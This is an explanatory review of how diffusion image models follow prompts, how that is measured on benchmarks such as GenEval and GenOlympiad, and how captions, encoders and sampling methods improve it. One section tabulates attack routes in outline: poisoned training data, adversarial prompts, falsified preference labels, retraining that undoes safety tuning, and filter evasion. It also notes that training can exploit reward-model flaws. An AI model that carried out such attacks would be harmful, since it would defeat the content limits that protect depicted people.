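# Text-image alignment in diffusion models: how it is improved and how it is attacked

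## How a prompt steers an image, and two ways it can go wrong

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known ones, including Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, are diffusion models. These neural networks start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. Developers train them to imitate the pictures in large captioned collections.

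A network can imitate captioned pictures very well and still draw the wrong thing. Researchers discuss this problem as one of alignment, which has two senses. Prompt following is how well the image matches the objects, counts, attributes and relations in the prompt. Content limits are what the developer or the law forbids the system to depict, whatever the prompt. Drawing four birds for a prompt that specifies three is a failure of prompt following. A sexual picture of a real person made without their consent breaches content limits, however closely it matches the prompt. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), treats both kinds of failure as misalignment. The field is still small. In a Google Scholar count they made in January 2026 for a revised version of the survey, 6.5% of alignment studies dealt with diffusion models and the rest with large language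 models.

### How the network learns to remove noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe on which later image models build. It repeats one short exercise over and over. Take a picture from the training set, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Choose a step number at random between 1 and 1,000. Draw random noise and mix it into the picture, only a trace of it at step 1 and almost nothing else at step 1,000:

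noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is a fixed number for each step, close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Its error, called the loss, is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. Training then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce this error.

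Suppose one pixel has the value 0.8, the noise drawn for it is −0.4, and a is 0.25. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054. The network receives 0.054 and should output −0.4, from which simple arithmetic recovers the 0.8. A single pixel isn't enough to work out the noise, but the network also receives all the others, and neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to have similar values. The network estimates all the noise separating the mixture from the clean picture, not just the noise added in the last step, as the derivation in *Generative Models* (2026) makes explicit.

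To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise in its input and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate (the original method also adds a little fresh noise), then feeds the result into the next round. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 rounds. A single jump would give a poor picture because the network is trained to minimise squared error. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, notes that when the input is all noise, the guess with the smallest expected error is the average of the training pictures, which is a blur. Small steps let the program settle on one picture gradually. Even so, the first estimate already shows the rough layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects, according to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*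 (2026). Much of what a prompt asks for therefore depends on the earliest steps.

### One prompt on its way through the model

A network called the text encoder first splits a prompt, such as "three yellow birds on a red fence", into words or pieces of words and turns each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They instead used T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, and froze its weights so that only the image side learned.

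Denoising usually happens on a compressed version of the picture. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid again at the end. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because working on full pixels required so much computation. The most powerful models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days to train on one graphics processor. Stable Diffusion grew out of this design.

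The words reach the picture through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues built into the denoising network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Each place in the grid supplies a query (a row of Q), and each word of the prompt supplies a key (K) and a value (V). The product of a query and a key measures how relevant that word is to that place. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the vectors, keeps these scores in a workable range. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and the place receives a mix of the words' values in those proportions. As an invented example that ignores the small words, suppose that for a spot on a bird's wing, "birds" scores 3, "yellow" scores 2, and "red" and "fence" each score 0. The shares are then about 68%, 25%, 3% and 3%, so the spot receives mostly the value for "birds" and some of the value for "yellow".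 For a spot lower down, "fence" and "red" may have the largest shares. The same calculation runs at every denoising step, in several layers of the network.

Nothing in the formula ties "yellow" to "birds" and "red" to "fence", so that link has to come from the embeddings or from what the denoiser learned about birds and fences. If "red" and "yellow" score equally at the spot on the wing, that spot gets equal amounts of both. The word "three" raises a further difficulty because the number of birds is a property of the whole picture, so what appears at one place in the grid has to depend on what appears at the others.

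Newer designs let information flow both ways between text and image. Esser and colleagues argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the network is not ideal. In Stable Diffusion 3, they put the text and image patches into one sequence, with separate weights for each, and the layers update both. The model takes embeddings from three text encoders, two CLIP models and a T5 (*oboro*, 2025). FLUX, another widely used family, extends the same approach, according to *ResDiT* (2025).

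### Guidance, or turning the prompt up

Cross-attention alone leaves the prompt with a rather weak hold on the picture. Nearly every text-to-image system therefore adds a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they hid the label from the network at random, in 10% or 20% of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. OpenAI's early model in *GLIDE* (2021) carried this over to text by sometimes swapping the caption for an empty one. At generation time the program runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt (the conditional prediction) and once without (the unconditional one), and exaggerates the difference:

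guided = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

Suppose that for one number in the grid the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional one 0.5. With w = 7.5, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Setting w to 1 gives plain 0.5, which is no guidance at all, and setting it to 0 would ignore the prompt. (Ho and Salimans count from a different zero: their weight of 6.5 is 7.5 here. Saharia and colleagues use a formula equivalent to the one above.)

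Ordinary sampling weighs each picture by how common it is and how well the network estimates it fits the prompt. Roughly, guidance raises the second factor to the power w. If two pictures are equally common but one fits twice as well, that one is twice as likely under ordinary sampling and about 181 times as likely at w = 7.5. This is an idealisation, and Ho and Salimans warn that the network's real predictions need not correspond to any consistent measure of fit.

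They also measured the drawback of raising the weight w on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted into classes. The Fréchet inception distance compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones (lower is better), and the Inception score rises when a classifier recognises the pictures easily. On 64 × 64 pixel images, as w went from 1.1 to 5 in the notation used here, the Inception score rose from 66 to 260, while the Fréchet inception distance worsened from 1.55 to 26.22. The pictures became easier to recognise but less varied as a set. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), diversity also fell on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

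Increasing w further also degrades individual images. Saharia and colleagues found that a larger weight improved the match with the text but produced highly saturated, unnatural images. They attributed this to a mismatch with the training images, whose pixel values lie between −1 and 1. Strong guidance pushes the predicted clean image outside that range, so the next step starts from an input unlike anything in training. The error compounds, and sometimes the process diverges. They introduced dynamic thresholding, which brings the values back into range at every step. Three years later, Song and Lai (2025) were still working on oversaturation in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, with tests on versions of Stable Diffusion up to 3.5.

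Guidance can only amplify differences already present in the network's predictions. If the predictions for "three yellow birds" and "four yellow birds" hardly differ, a large w makes the birds more pronounced, and perhaps yellower, but doesn't make their number any more likely to be correct.

Most open image models since 2024 are flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models to which all of the above applies with small changes. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest form, which mixes random noise with a training picture as (1 − t) × noise + t × picture, with t anywhere between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and predicts the velocity, picture − noise, which is the direction from noise to picture. The pixel from before, with noise −0.4 and value 0.8, has a velocity of 1.2 all along its path. To generate an image, the program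 starts at noise and follows the predicted velocities. Esser and colleagues point out that a perfectly straight path would need only one step. The learned paths are straighter than those of diffusion but not perfectly straight, because the network has to average over many crossing lines, so in practice the method needs fewer steps than diffusion but more than one (*StocBench* (2026) explains this well). When Esser and colleagues compared 61 training variants, the plain straight-line version had an average rank of 5.67, behind an ordinary diffusion recipe at 2.88. It took first place, at 1.54, only after they concentrated the training on the middle of the path, where the prediction is hardest.

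### Why a likely picture need not be the correct one

The loss in all these methods measures how well the network recovers noise, or velocity, from captioned pictures. Ho and colleagues showed that their version is a weighted form of a bound on likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data. A low loss thus means that the model assigns high probability to real pictures. The loss has no separate term for whether an image contains the right number of birds or whether the right object is yellow. Ho and colleagues also found that most of the information in their models' description of a picture concerned details that people cannot perceive.

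Training also does little to make the network use the caption's details. When the noise is light, the three birds are still visible in the noisy image, so the word "three" adds nothing. The caption adds information only when the noise is heaviest, and even then the network can cut much of its error by getting the general scene right. An extra bird affects only a small patch of the image and may look realistic.

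The familiar errors follow from this. A model may draw the wrong number of birds because a photograph of four birds on a fence is as likely as one of three. It may swap attributes because "yellow birds on a red fence" and "red birds on a yellow fence" contain the same words, so an encoder or denoiser that is weak on word order treats them almost alike. It may leave out objects because a training caption can mention a fence when the photograph shows only one post, and a model trained on such pairs learns that a fence in the prompt need not be prominent in the image. Unusual combinations are most prone to these errors because the training data contains few examples of them, so the model tends more strongly towards common pictures, such as brown sparrows on a brown fence.

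Tests on Imagen fit this account. Saharia and colleagues showed raters an image with its caption and asked whether the caption described it accurately, scoring "yes" as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. On everyday captions from COCO, a standard set of photographs, Imagen's pictures scored 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9, so by that measure the problem hardly existed in 2022. But the COCO captions were too ordinary to tell models apart, so the team wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories that include colours, numbers of objects, spatial relations and unusual interactions. On DrawBench, raters preferred the T5 encoder to CLIP for its match with the text, although the two had performed about equally on COCO. These are a developer's tests of its own model, which is now old, but they show that a good average on likely prompts can hide weakness on unlikely ones. CLIP score,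 the usual automatic measure, would also have missed some of this weakness, because CLIP counts badly. Later benchmarks such as GenEval check objects and attributes more directly.

### When the two senses of alignment conflict

Sometimes improving alignment in one sense also improves it in the other. If an innocent prompt about a beach produces a nude, the model has failed to follow the prompt and breached its content limits, and better prompt following would fix both problems.

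When a prompt is harmful, following it conflicts with producing an acceptable image. Each improvement in how a model renders names, poses and relations also improves how it renders forbidden scenes. The guidance formula contains the prompt and a weight, but no term for whether the prompt is acceptable. Preference tuning, which is further training on pairs of images labeled with the one a judge preferred, has the same problem. Judges who look only at the match with the text will prefer the more faithful of two harmful pictures.

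Safety measures can also make a model worse at following harmless prompts. Training a model to be worse at nudity may make it worse at anatomy, and a block on blood may also stop a request for a hospital scene. The size of these side effects varies between systems and has to be measured. A claim that a model is "better aligned" is of little use until readers know which sense of alignment its developers measured.

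### Where people can improve or attack a system

Six parts of a system decide what it draws and what it refuses to draw. Each is open to improvement and to attack.

| Part | How developers improve it | How attackers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Accurate captions; removal of unwanted pictures | Planted examples that make the trained model misbehave in a chosen way |
| Text encoder | Embeddings that keep counts and word order | Prompts that exploit the gap between wording and embedding |
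| Preference data | More pairs and more careful judges | False labels or doctored pairs |
| Reward model (a network that scores images for a prompt) | Closer agreement with human judgement | Corruption through its training pairs |
| Weights of the image model | Preference tuning; safety tuning, which suppresses certain content | Further training that undoes the safety tuning |
| Filters on prompts and finished images | Better detection with fewer false alarms | Prompts or images that the filter misjudges |

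Some of these parts can also fail without an attacker. Training can exploit flaws in a reward model, so that scores rise but the pictures get no better. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 98 papers, treats small changes in the prompt as both a test of robustness and a means of attack. It distinguishes these changes from backdoors, which are hidden faults that a specific input triggers, and from the leakage of private training pictures.

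An attacker's options depend on which parts of the system they can reach. A website user controls only the prompt and perhaps an uploaded image, so their attacks target the encoder and the filters. Someone who publishes pictures online may get them into a future model's training data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model or run it without the filter.

Outsiders can study only what a developer reveals, and developers' papers vary in how much they disclose. Google described Imagen in detail: the frozen T5-XXL encoder, a denoiser of 2 billion parameters, and two further diffusion models of 600 million and 400 million parameters that enlarge the picture from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. OpenAI explained GLIDE's guidance method, but Esser and colleagues count its later DALL-E 3 among the closed-source models. Stability AI published the design of Stable Diffusion 3,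 yet *oboro* lists the model's training data, the first row of the table, as undisclosed. A paper also describes one model at one date, so the 2022 Imagen paper does not establish what a Google product runs today. A closed product may not even be a pure diffusion model.

Researchers have mostly studied the models they can access. Nearly all the studies of robustness, fairness and backdoors that Zhang and colleagues tabulate used Stable Diffusion, so the evidence on failures is much better for open models than for the closed products that many people use.

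## Measuring prompt following, from GenEval to GenOlympiad

People can easily tell whether a picture shows three birds or four, but paying them to check thousands of pictures from dozens of models is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automatic measures, which can give the same picture very different scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is unsuitable because it measures only realism, not whether pictures match their prompts.

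Suppose a model receives the prompt "three yellow birds on a red fence" and produces a sharp, attractive picture that matches the prompt except that it shows four birds.

### Four ways to score the same picture

CLIPScore is the simplest measure. CLIP embeds the picture and the prompt, and the score rises with the similarity of the two embeddings. The four-bird picture scores about as well as a correct one because it has the birds, the fence and both colours, and CLIP is poor at counting. The score also doesn't show which part of the prompt went wrong. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared six similarity and reward scores with human labels on 600 generated images. The best of the six reached a rank correlation of 27.7, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Many of the prompts contained negations, which CLIP handles badly, so the correlation may well be higher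 for ordinary prompts.

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks pictures with an object detector, a network that finds objects of known kinds and marks where each one is. Its prompts are short templates such as "a photo of four microwaves". The detector lists the objects, CLIP helps to identify their colours, and fixed rules compare the result with the prompt. If the prompt specifies three birds and the detector finds all four in the picture, the picture correctly fails, and anyone can see why. However, if one of the four half hides another, the detector may find only three, and the picture wrongly passes. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) points out that detectors also struggle with artistic styles that are rare in their training pictures.

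TIFA replaces the detector with questions. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, such as whether there are birds, how many there are and what colour they are. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a text and replies in text, then answers them. With six questions and one wrong answer, the four-bird picture scores 83%, which is high if the user needed exactly three birds. VQAScore asks only whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the score. The four-bird picture could score high or low, depending on how well the model counts.

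The accuracy of both methods is limited by the model that answers the questions. Elfatairy and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With separate questions for each requirement, mPLUG, a model commonly used with TIFA, scored 16.0, the model behind VQAScore 49.9, and the newer Qwen3-VL-32B 74.3. With a single question about the whole prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 48.2. Individual annotators scored 65.6 against the majority of their colleagues, so some of these images were hard for people too.

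Arenas go back to human judgement. On sites such as LMArena, visitors see the output of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice for ranking image models. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The four-bird picture could easily beat a picture with the right number of birds but dull light, because voters look at the whole picture and many won't count. Ratings reflect what people like, but we can't tell from them why a model lost. Replacing the voters with software is also difficult. When Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model score images one at a time, its choices matched human preferences in 49.1% of cases. Showing it both images together raised this to 60.5%.

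### GenEval's rise and its ageing judge

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 at the benchmark's launch in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Some of the gain may come from training on prompts that resemble the benchmark's templates, which Elfatairy and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of detector-based tests. The detector's own mistakes also begin to matter near the top of the scale.

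The evidence for such mistakes comes from *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026). Its method checks a generated picture against a list of requirements, then edits or regenerates it until the checks pass or a budget runs out. It scored 90.0% on GenEval, whose detector marked 227 of its pictures as failures. The team gave those pictures to GPT-5.5, which judged that 190 of them (83.7%) satisfied the prompt. The detector had counted three microwaves instead of four in one picture and failed to recognise a blue carrot in another. GPT-5.5 overturned all 16 failures on prompts with two objects and 35 of the 41 on counting. If all its judgements were correct and the detector never passed a faulty picture, the true score would be roughly 98%.

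The second condition is a big assumption, because the team audited only the failures. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, and Mun and colleagues had some reason to discount the benchmark, since two rival methods scored above 96% on it. So the audit doesn't give the detector's overall error rate, but it does make a gap of two or three points between models near 0.90 hard to take seriously.

GenEval 2, which Kamath, Chang and colleagues published in 2025, changes the prompts and the scoring method. Each of its 800 prompts combines three to ten elementary requirements. "Two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin" has ten: three kinds of object, two counts, three attributes and two relations. The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers a question about each requirement. The score uses the probability the model gives to the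 correct answer, rather than marking each answer right or wrong.

There are two ways to average these probabilities. Suppose the correct answer for the four-bird picture has a probability of 0.99 for five requirements and 0.02 for the count. The arithmetic mean is 0.83, close to the TIFA score. The geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the six numbers) is 0.52. One failed requirement lowers the geometric mean much more, so it is a better measure of whether the picture follows the whole prompt, although 0.52 is still a lenient score for a picture that failed.

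Mun and colleagues ran the open model FLUX.2-klein-9B on both benchmarks. It scored 85.0% on GenEval. On GenEval 2, its arithmetic score was 79.06% and its geometric score only 34.16%. Objects were present 96% of the time, but counts were right only 58% of the time and actions 38%. The geometric score fell from 63% on prompts with three requirements to 17% on those with ten. Even a model that is fairly reliable on each requirement would be expected to do much worse on longer prompts. If it met each requirement 79% of the time, it would meet ten independent requirements together only 9% of the time.

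### GenOlympiad and exact constraints

GenEval 2 makes prompts harder mainly by adding requirements. GenOlympiad, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, focuses on requirements that a picture must meet exactly. Its 801 prompts average 199 words and cover nine abilities. The table shows the percentage of tasks for each ability that three systems got completely right. Two of the systems are image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. The third, GPT-6 Astra, is a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture.

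| Ability | Example of a task | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-6 Astra (by code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | Twelve lines of rhyme, each ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 65.4 |
| Latent computation | 23 dice whose faces add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 58.4 |
| Counterfactual instructions | A football team celebrating its defeat | 27.8 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbolic systems | A molecule drawn from its chemical notation | 25.6 | 20.5 | 45.5 |
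| Long-range consistency | A comic character with the same hat and rings in every panel | 24.4 | 9.8 | 30.0 |
| Quantity and precision | Exactly 35 objects | 17.1 | 13.2 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets from different heights landing in different places | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | A scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | The correct time difference between two countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 27.5 |
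| All tasks | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 40.5 |

Scoring begins with easy questions. For the dice, these include whether the picture shows many dice and whether their top faces are visible. A picture gets zero if any of these answers is wrong. If it passes, it is scored on the hard questions, which are whether there are 23 dice and whether they add up to 131. A task has 2.2 hard questions on average.

For 557 of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, helps to draw evidence on the image, in this case a box around each die. It then checks whether the boxes are in the right places, and the drawing step repeats until they are or the attempts run out. A fixed program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers on the dice, because a vision-language model may well miscount if asked directly. For a compass whose needle should point towards the setting sun, the evidence is a line extending the needle and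 an outline of the sun, and the program checks whether they cross.

The strict score is the percentage of scored tasks in which the image passes every hard question. The relaxed score gives weighted credit for each hard question passed. A picture with 23 dice that add up to 130 would earn no credit under strict scoring but some under relaxed scoring.

Hu and colleagues compared the procedure's answers with the majority answers of 41 paid annotators on 365 questions and found 95.3% agreement. Much of this agreement depends on the drawn evidence. On 117 questions that needed it, a vision-language model, when asked directly, agreed with people 68.4% of the time, while the full procedure agreed 91.5% of the time. In 13 of the 17 disagreements overall, the procedure rejected something that people had accepted, so it is a little too strict. It also needs many calls to the vision-language model,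 an average of 59.5 for each image.

Nano Banana Pro came first among the image models, with 23.9 on the strict score and 40.0 on the relaxed one. The paper ranks GPT-Image-2.5 second, with 14.9 and 29.6, but in its results ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro is slightly ahead on the strict score, at 15.1, and behind on the relaxed score, at 28.4. The strict gap is too small to matter, since a second run of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2. Open models did far worse on the strict score, with 3.5 for FLUX.2 dev and 1.3 for the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Later releases of the closed products generally scored higher. The four OpenAI image models tested scored 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9, in order of release. Google's Nano Banana 2 is an exception, scoring only 12.4 even though it came out after Nano Banana Pro.

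These scores are low partly by design. Claude Opus 5 drafted about 1,600 task ideas from hand-written examples of typical failures by GPT-Image-2. The team then tried tasks on five image models and dropped the ones that were too easy. GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% on GenExam, an earlier set of drawing tasks from school and university subjects, but only 10.2 here. The filtering may also account for some of the lead held by the top three image models, GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro. None of them was among the five models used to filter the tasks, whereas GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 were.

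The results of GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code, help show where the difficulty lies. A program can draw exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times, whereas a diffusion model has to get the number right while removing noise from the whole picture. Astra could also work out the answer before drawing, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored higher too when a language model rewrote its prompts. But Astra's pictures scored lower on an automatic rating of appearance, with 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

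Hu and colleagues also compared their scores with rankings from three arenas and found a strong correlation. An exception was Nano Banana Pro, which met more of the exact constraints than any other image model but ranked in the middle of all three arenas.

### Pictures that the procedure cannot score

Every attempt to draw evidence may fail if the objects are tiny, overlap heavily or have nearly the same colour as the background, or if the text is illegible. GenOlympiad then withholds the task and leaves it out of that model's average rather than guessing, because a guess based on misplaced boxes would be of little use.

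Leaving tasks out can still bias the result. If a hypothetical model makes 100 pictures, of which 5 are correct, 75 are wrong and 20 have no usable evidence, its strict score is 5 out of 80, or 6.3%. The true figure would be 5% if those 20 were all wrong and 25% if they were all correct.

Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the model. Hu and colleagues found that the share of withheld tasks falls as the strict score rises, with a rank correlation of −0.92 across 25 systems. The most likely explanation is that weaker models produce more muddled pictures, most of which would have failed, so withholding them raises the weaker models' scores. But the procedure can also fail on a correct picture of 35 small, overlapping objects, and withholding that picture removes a success from the model's score. Each model is therefore scored on a slightly different set of tasks. This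 hardly matters for the gap between Nano Banana Pro and Stable Diffusion, but it is another reason to ignore differences of a point or so.

### Asking for something to be absent

A prompt such as "a non-red cup" can also state what the picture must not show. Few benchmarks test this, and it is easy to test badly. A model can pass a poor test of "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench, or of "a cup that is not flying" without processing the word "not".

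Elfatairy and colleagues wrote 4,800 prompts to avoid these traps. Every named object must appear, and a language model chose properties that the object could plausibly have. The prompts contain up to two positive and two negated statements about colour, material, direction, distance, relative size or depth. Matched pairs, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", differ only in the negation. Like GenEval, the scoring uses an object detector, but this one is much newer and works alongside separate networks for outlines, attributes and depth. The scoring reached a kappa of 72.0 against the human labels, close to that of the best vision-language model, so GenEval's problem is more that its detector is old than that it uses one.

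Eleven open model configurations generated 211,200 images. Nine scored lower on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by 22.7 points on average. FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 72.8% to 29.0%. The two exceptions were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored only about 36% on positive statements. No model exceeded 8.4% on prompts with two positive and two negated statements.

Average accuracy fell most for colour, from 85.0% to 31.3%. A model that ignored the phrase "non-red" would do far better, because the benchmark uses ten colours and a cup in a randomly chosen colour would avoid red nine times out of ten. Mentioning red evidently makes a red cup more likely. Cross-attention may explain this. The word "red" contributes its value vector to the image, and the "non-" in front of it changes little unless the text encoder or the denoiser has learned to reverse that effect.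 In 41.5% of all failed statements in the study, positive and negated together, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

The other categories are harder to interpret. Negating "near" or "far" made little difference, and on depth the models did slightly better with negated statements. But more than half of the passes on negated depth statements came from images in which the program found no clear front-to-back order, which the rules count as success. Elfatairy and colleagues also had no control prompts that left the property out, so their results show whether a forbidden property was absent, but not whether the negation caused its absence.

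### Prompt following in late 2026

Even an open model of modest size now follows most ordinary prompts. On GenEval, FLUX.2-klein-9B drew single objects correctly every time and pairs of objects 96% of the time. Mun and colleagues also tested it on 600 short natural-language prompts from another benchmark, UniGenBench++. It passed 82% of the individual checks, including 98% of those on style, and met every check for 61% of the prompts. It did worst on written text, where it passed 41% of the checks.

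Even the best closed models often fail to meet exact constraints. Nano Banana Pro, the strongest image model on GenOlympiad, fully satisfied fewer than one in four of the tasks that the procedure could score. The team picked those tasks for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't measure how often everyday prompts fail, but it does apply to users who need exact results, such as 35 objects rather than 34.

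## Better captions, stronger text encoders and prompt rewriting

An image model learns what the words in a prompt mean from its training captions. If the captions rarely state how many birds sit on a fence, the model has little reason to connect the word "three" with three birds. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the trouble with prompt following to poor captions, so OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 mostly on machine-written captions.

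### Rewriting the training captions

Most captions in web collections come from alt text, the description that a website attaches to a picture. It usually names the main subject and little else. Betker and colleagues list details that are often missing: background objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, ordinary colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. Some captions don't describe the picture at all, such as the alt text for one photograph of a bathtub, which was an advertisement for a plumbing shop.

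The team therefore trained a captioner, a language model that receives a CLIP embedding of a picture and writes a caption one token at a time. Training raises the probability of each token in the real caption, given the picture and the preceding tokens. The first version learned from web captions and, like them, tended to leave out details. The team trained it further on captions of the main subject to produce a captioner for short descriptions, then repeated the process with long captions that covered the background, visible text, style and colours. For the bathtub, the short caption mentions a white tub on a wooden floor, and the long one adds three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant.

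To measure the effect, Betker and colleagues trained three image models that differed only in their training captions. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions and one used 95% long synthetic captions. Both models trained on synthetic captions had slightly higher CLIP scores than the first model when the test prompts were original captions, and much higher scores when the prompts were long synthetic captions. The team also compared different shares of long synthetic captions. A share of 95% worked better than 80% or 90%, and they stopped the 65% run early because the model did so badly.

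DALL·E 3 was trained on the same mixture of 95% synthetic and 5% original captions. The original captions were included because captioning models repeat patterns, such as starting every caption with "a", and an image model trained only on synthetic captions may work badly with prompts that people write.

On DrawBench, the set of difficult prompts from the Imagen paper, a vision model based on GPT-4 rated 70.4% of DALL·E 3's pictures as correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL·E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. The vision model was no better than chance at counting, but human raters also preferred DALL·E 3. The gap doesn't measure the value of better captions, because DALL·E 3 had many other improvements that the team did not test separately. Only the comparison of the three otherwise identical models isolates the effect of the captions, and it relies on CLIP score, which a wrong count barely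 changes.

DALL·E 3 also inherited the captioner's weaknesses. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, and DALL·E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL·E 3 was unreliable when a prompt named a species. Google also used synthetic captions for a later version of Imagen, and varied their wording by having several language models write them under different instructions.

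### Language models as text encoders

A detailed caption helps only if the text encoder preserves the details. In 2022, Imagen's raters preferred T5 to CLIP on difficult prompts, and some developers of open models have since turned to newer language models. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three open models that illustrate the change. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses CLIP and T5. Qwen-Image-2512 uses Qwen2.5-VL, which handles both text and images, and FLUX.2-klein-base-4B uses the language model Qwen3.

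In these encoders, each word's embedding depends on the words around it. The embedding for "birds" in "three yellow birds on a red fence" can therefore encode both their color and their number. Newer encoders can also take longer prompts. According to Hu and colleagues, Qwen-Image accepts up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 512 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

With ordinary cross-attention, if a prompt asks for three birds, the image network receives the same embedding for "three" however many birds are forming. Stable Diffusion 3 was the first model in its family to process text and image jointly, which lets each layer update that embedding with information from the image patches. The patches can then use the updated version in the next layer. This gives the network a way to compare the requested number with the emerging picture, though it may not learn to do so during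 training.

Models with better encoders still fail to meet exact constraints. On GenOlympiad's strict score, the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image reached only 2.2 and FLUX.2-klein-9B 2.9. These models also differ in size and training data, so their scores don't show how much the encoder contributes.

### Steering attention during generation

It is also possible to leave the weights alone and do more work on each picture. Attend-and-Excite, a method for Stable Diffusion that researchers at Tel Aviv University published in 2023, tries to prevent missing objects by adjusting the picture while it is still forming. For a prompt about a bird and a fence, it works as follows:

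1. The user marks "bird" and "fence" as the words for objects that must appear.
2. During a denoising step, the program reads how much attention each place in the image grid gives to each of these words.
3. It finds the highest value for each word. If "bird" reaches 0.8 somewhere but "fence" never exceeds 0.3, the fence is more likely to be missing.
4. It computes a loss of 1 minus the lower of the two peaks, here 0.7.
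5. It works out how to change the noisy picture to reduce this loss, makes a small change in that direction and then carries out the normal denoising step.

The program repeats this during roughly the first half of the steps, when the layout is taking shape, and makes several changes at certain steps if a peak is still too low. Each change requires a backward pass, which traces the loss back through the network and takes more computation than just running it. The loss requires only one strong peak, so the method can help a missing fence appear but can't ensure that the image contains three birds.

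### Making more pictures and correcting them

Best-of-n sampling requires no access to the model's internals. The program generates n pictures from different random noise, another model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of being correct, at least one of 32 would be correct about 97% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because the scorer may choose the wrong picture and the hardest prompts may almost never produce a correct one.

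Mun and colleagues compared this approach with methods that check and correct images. Every method used FLUX.2-klein-9B and was limited to 32 runs of the image generator or editor per prompt. The accuracy column gives the geometric score on GenEval 2, and the other columns show the average resources used per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Image-model runs | Language-model calls | Language-model tokens |
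|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 34.16% | 1.0 | none | none |
| Best of 32 | 41.60% | 32.0 | none (a separate model ranks the pictures) | not counted |
| T2I-Copilot | 36.56% | 1.24 | 4.48 | 15,200 |
| RAISE | 52.23% | 19.8 | 9.12 | 49,400 |
| EPIC | 71.46% | 13.6 | 2.53 | 9,200 |

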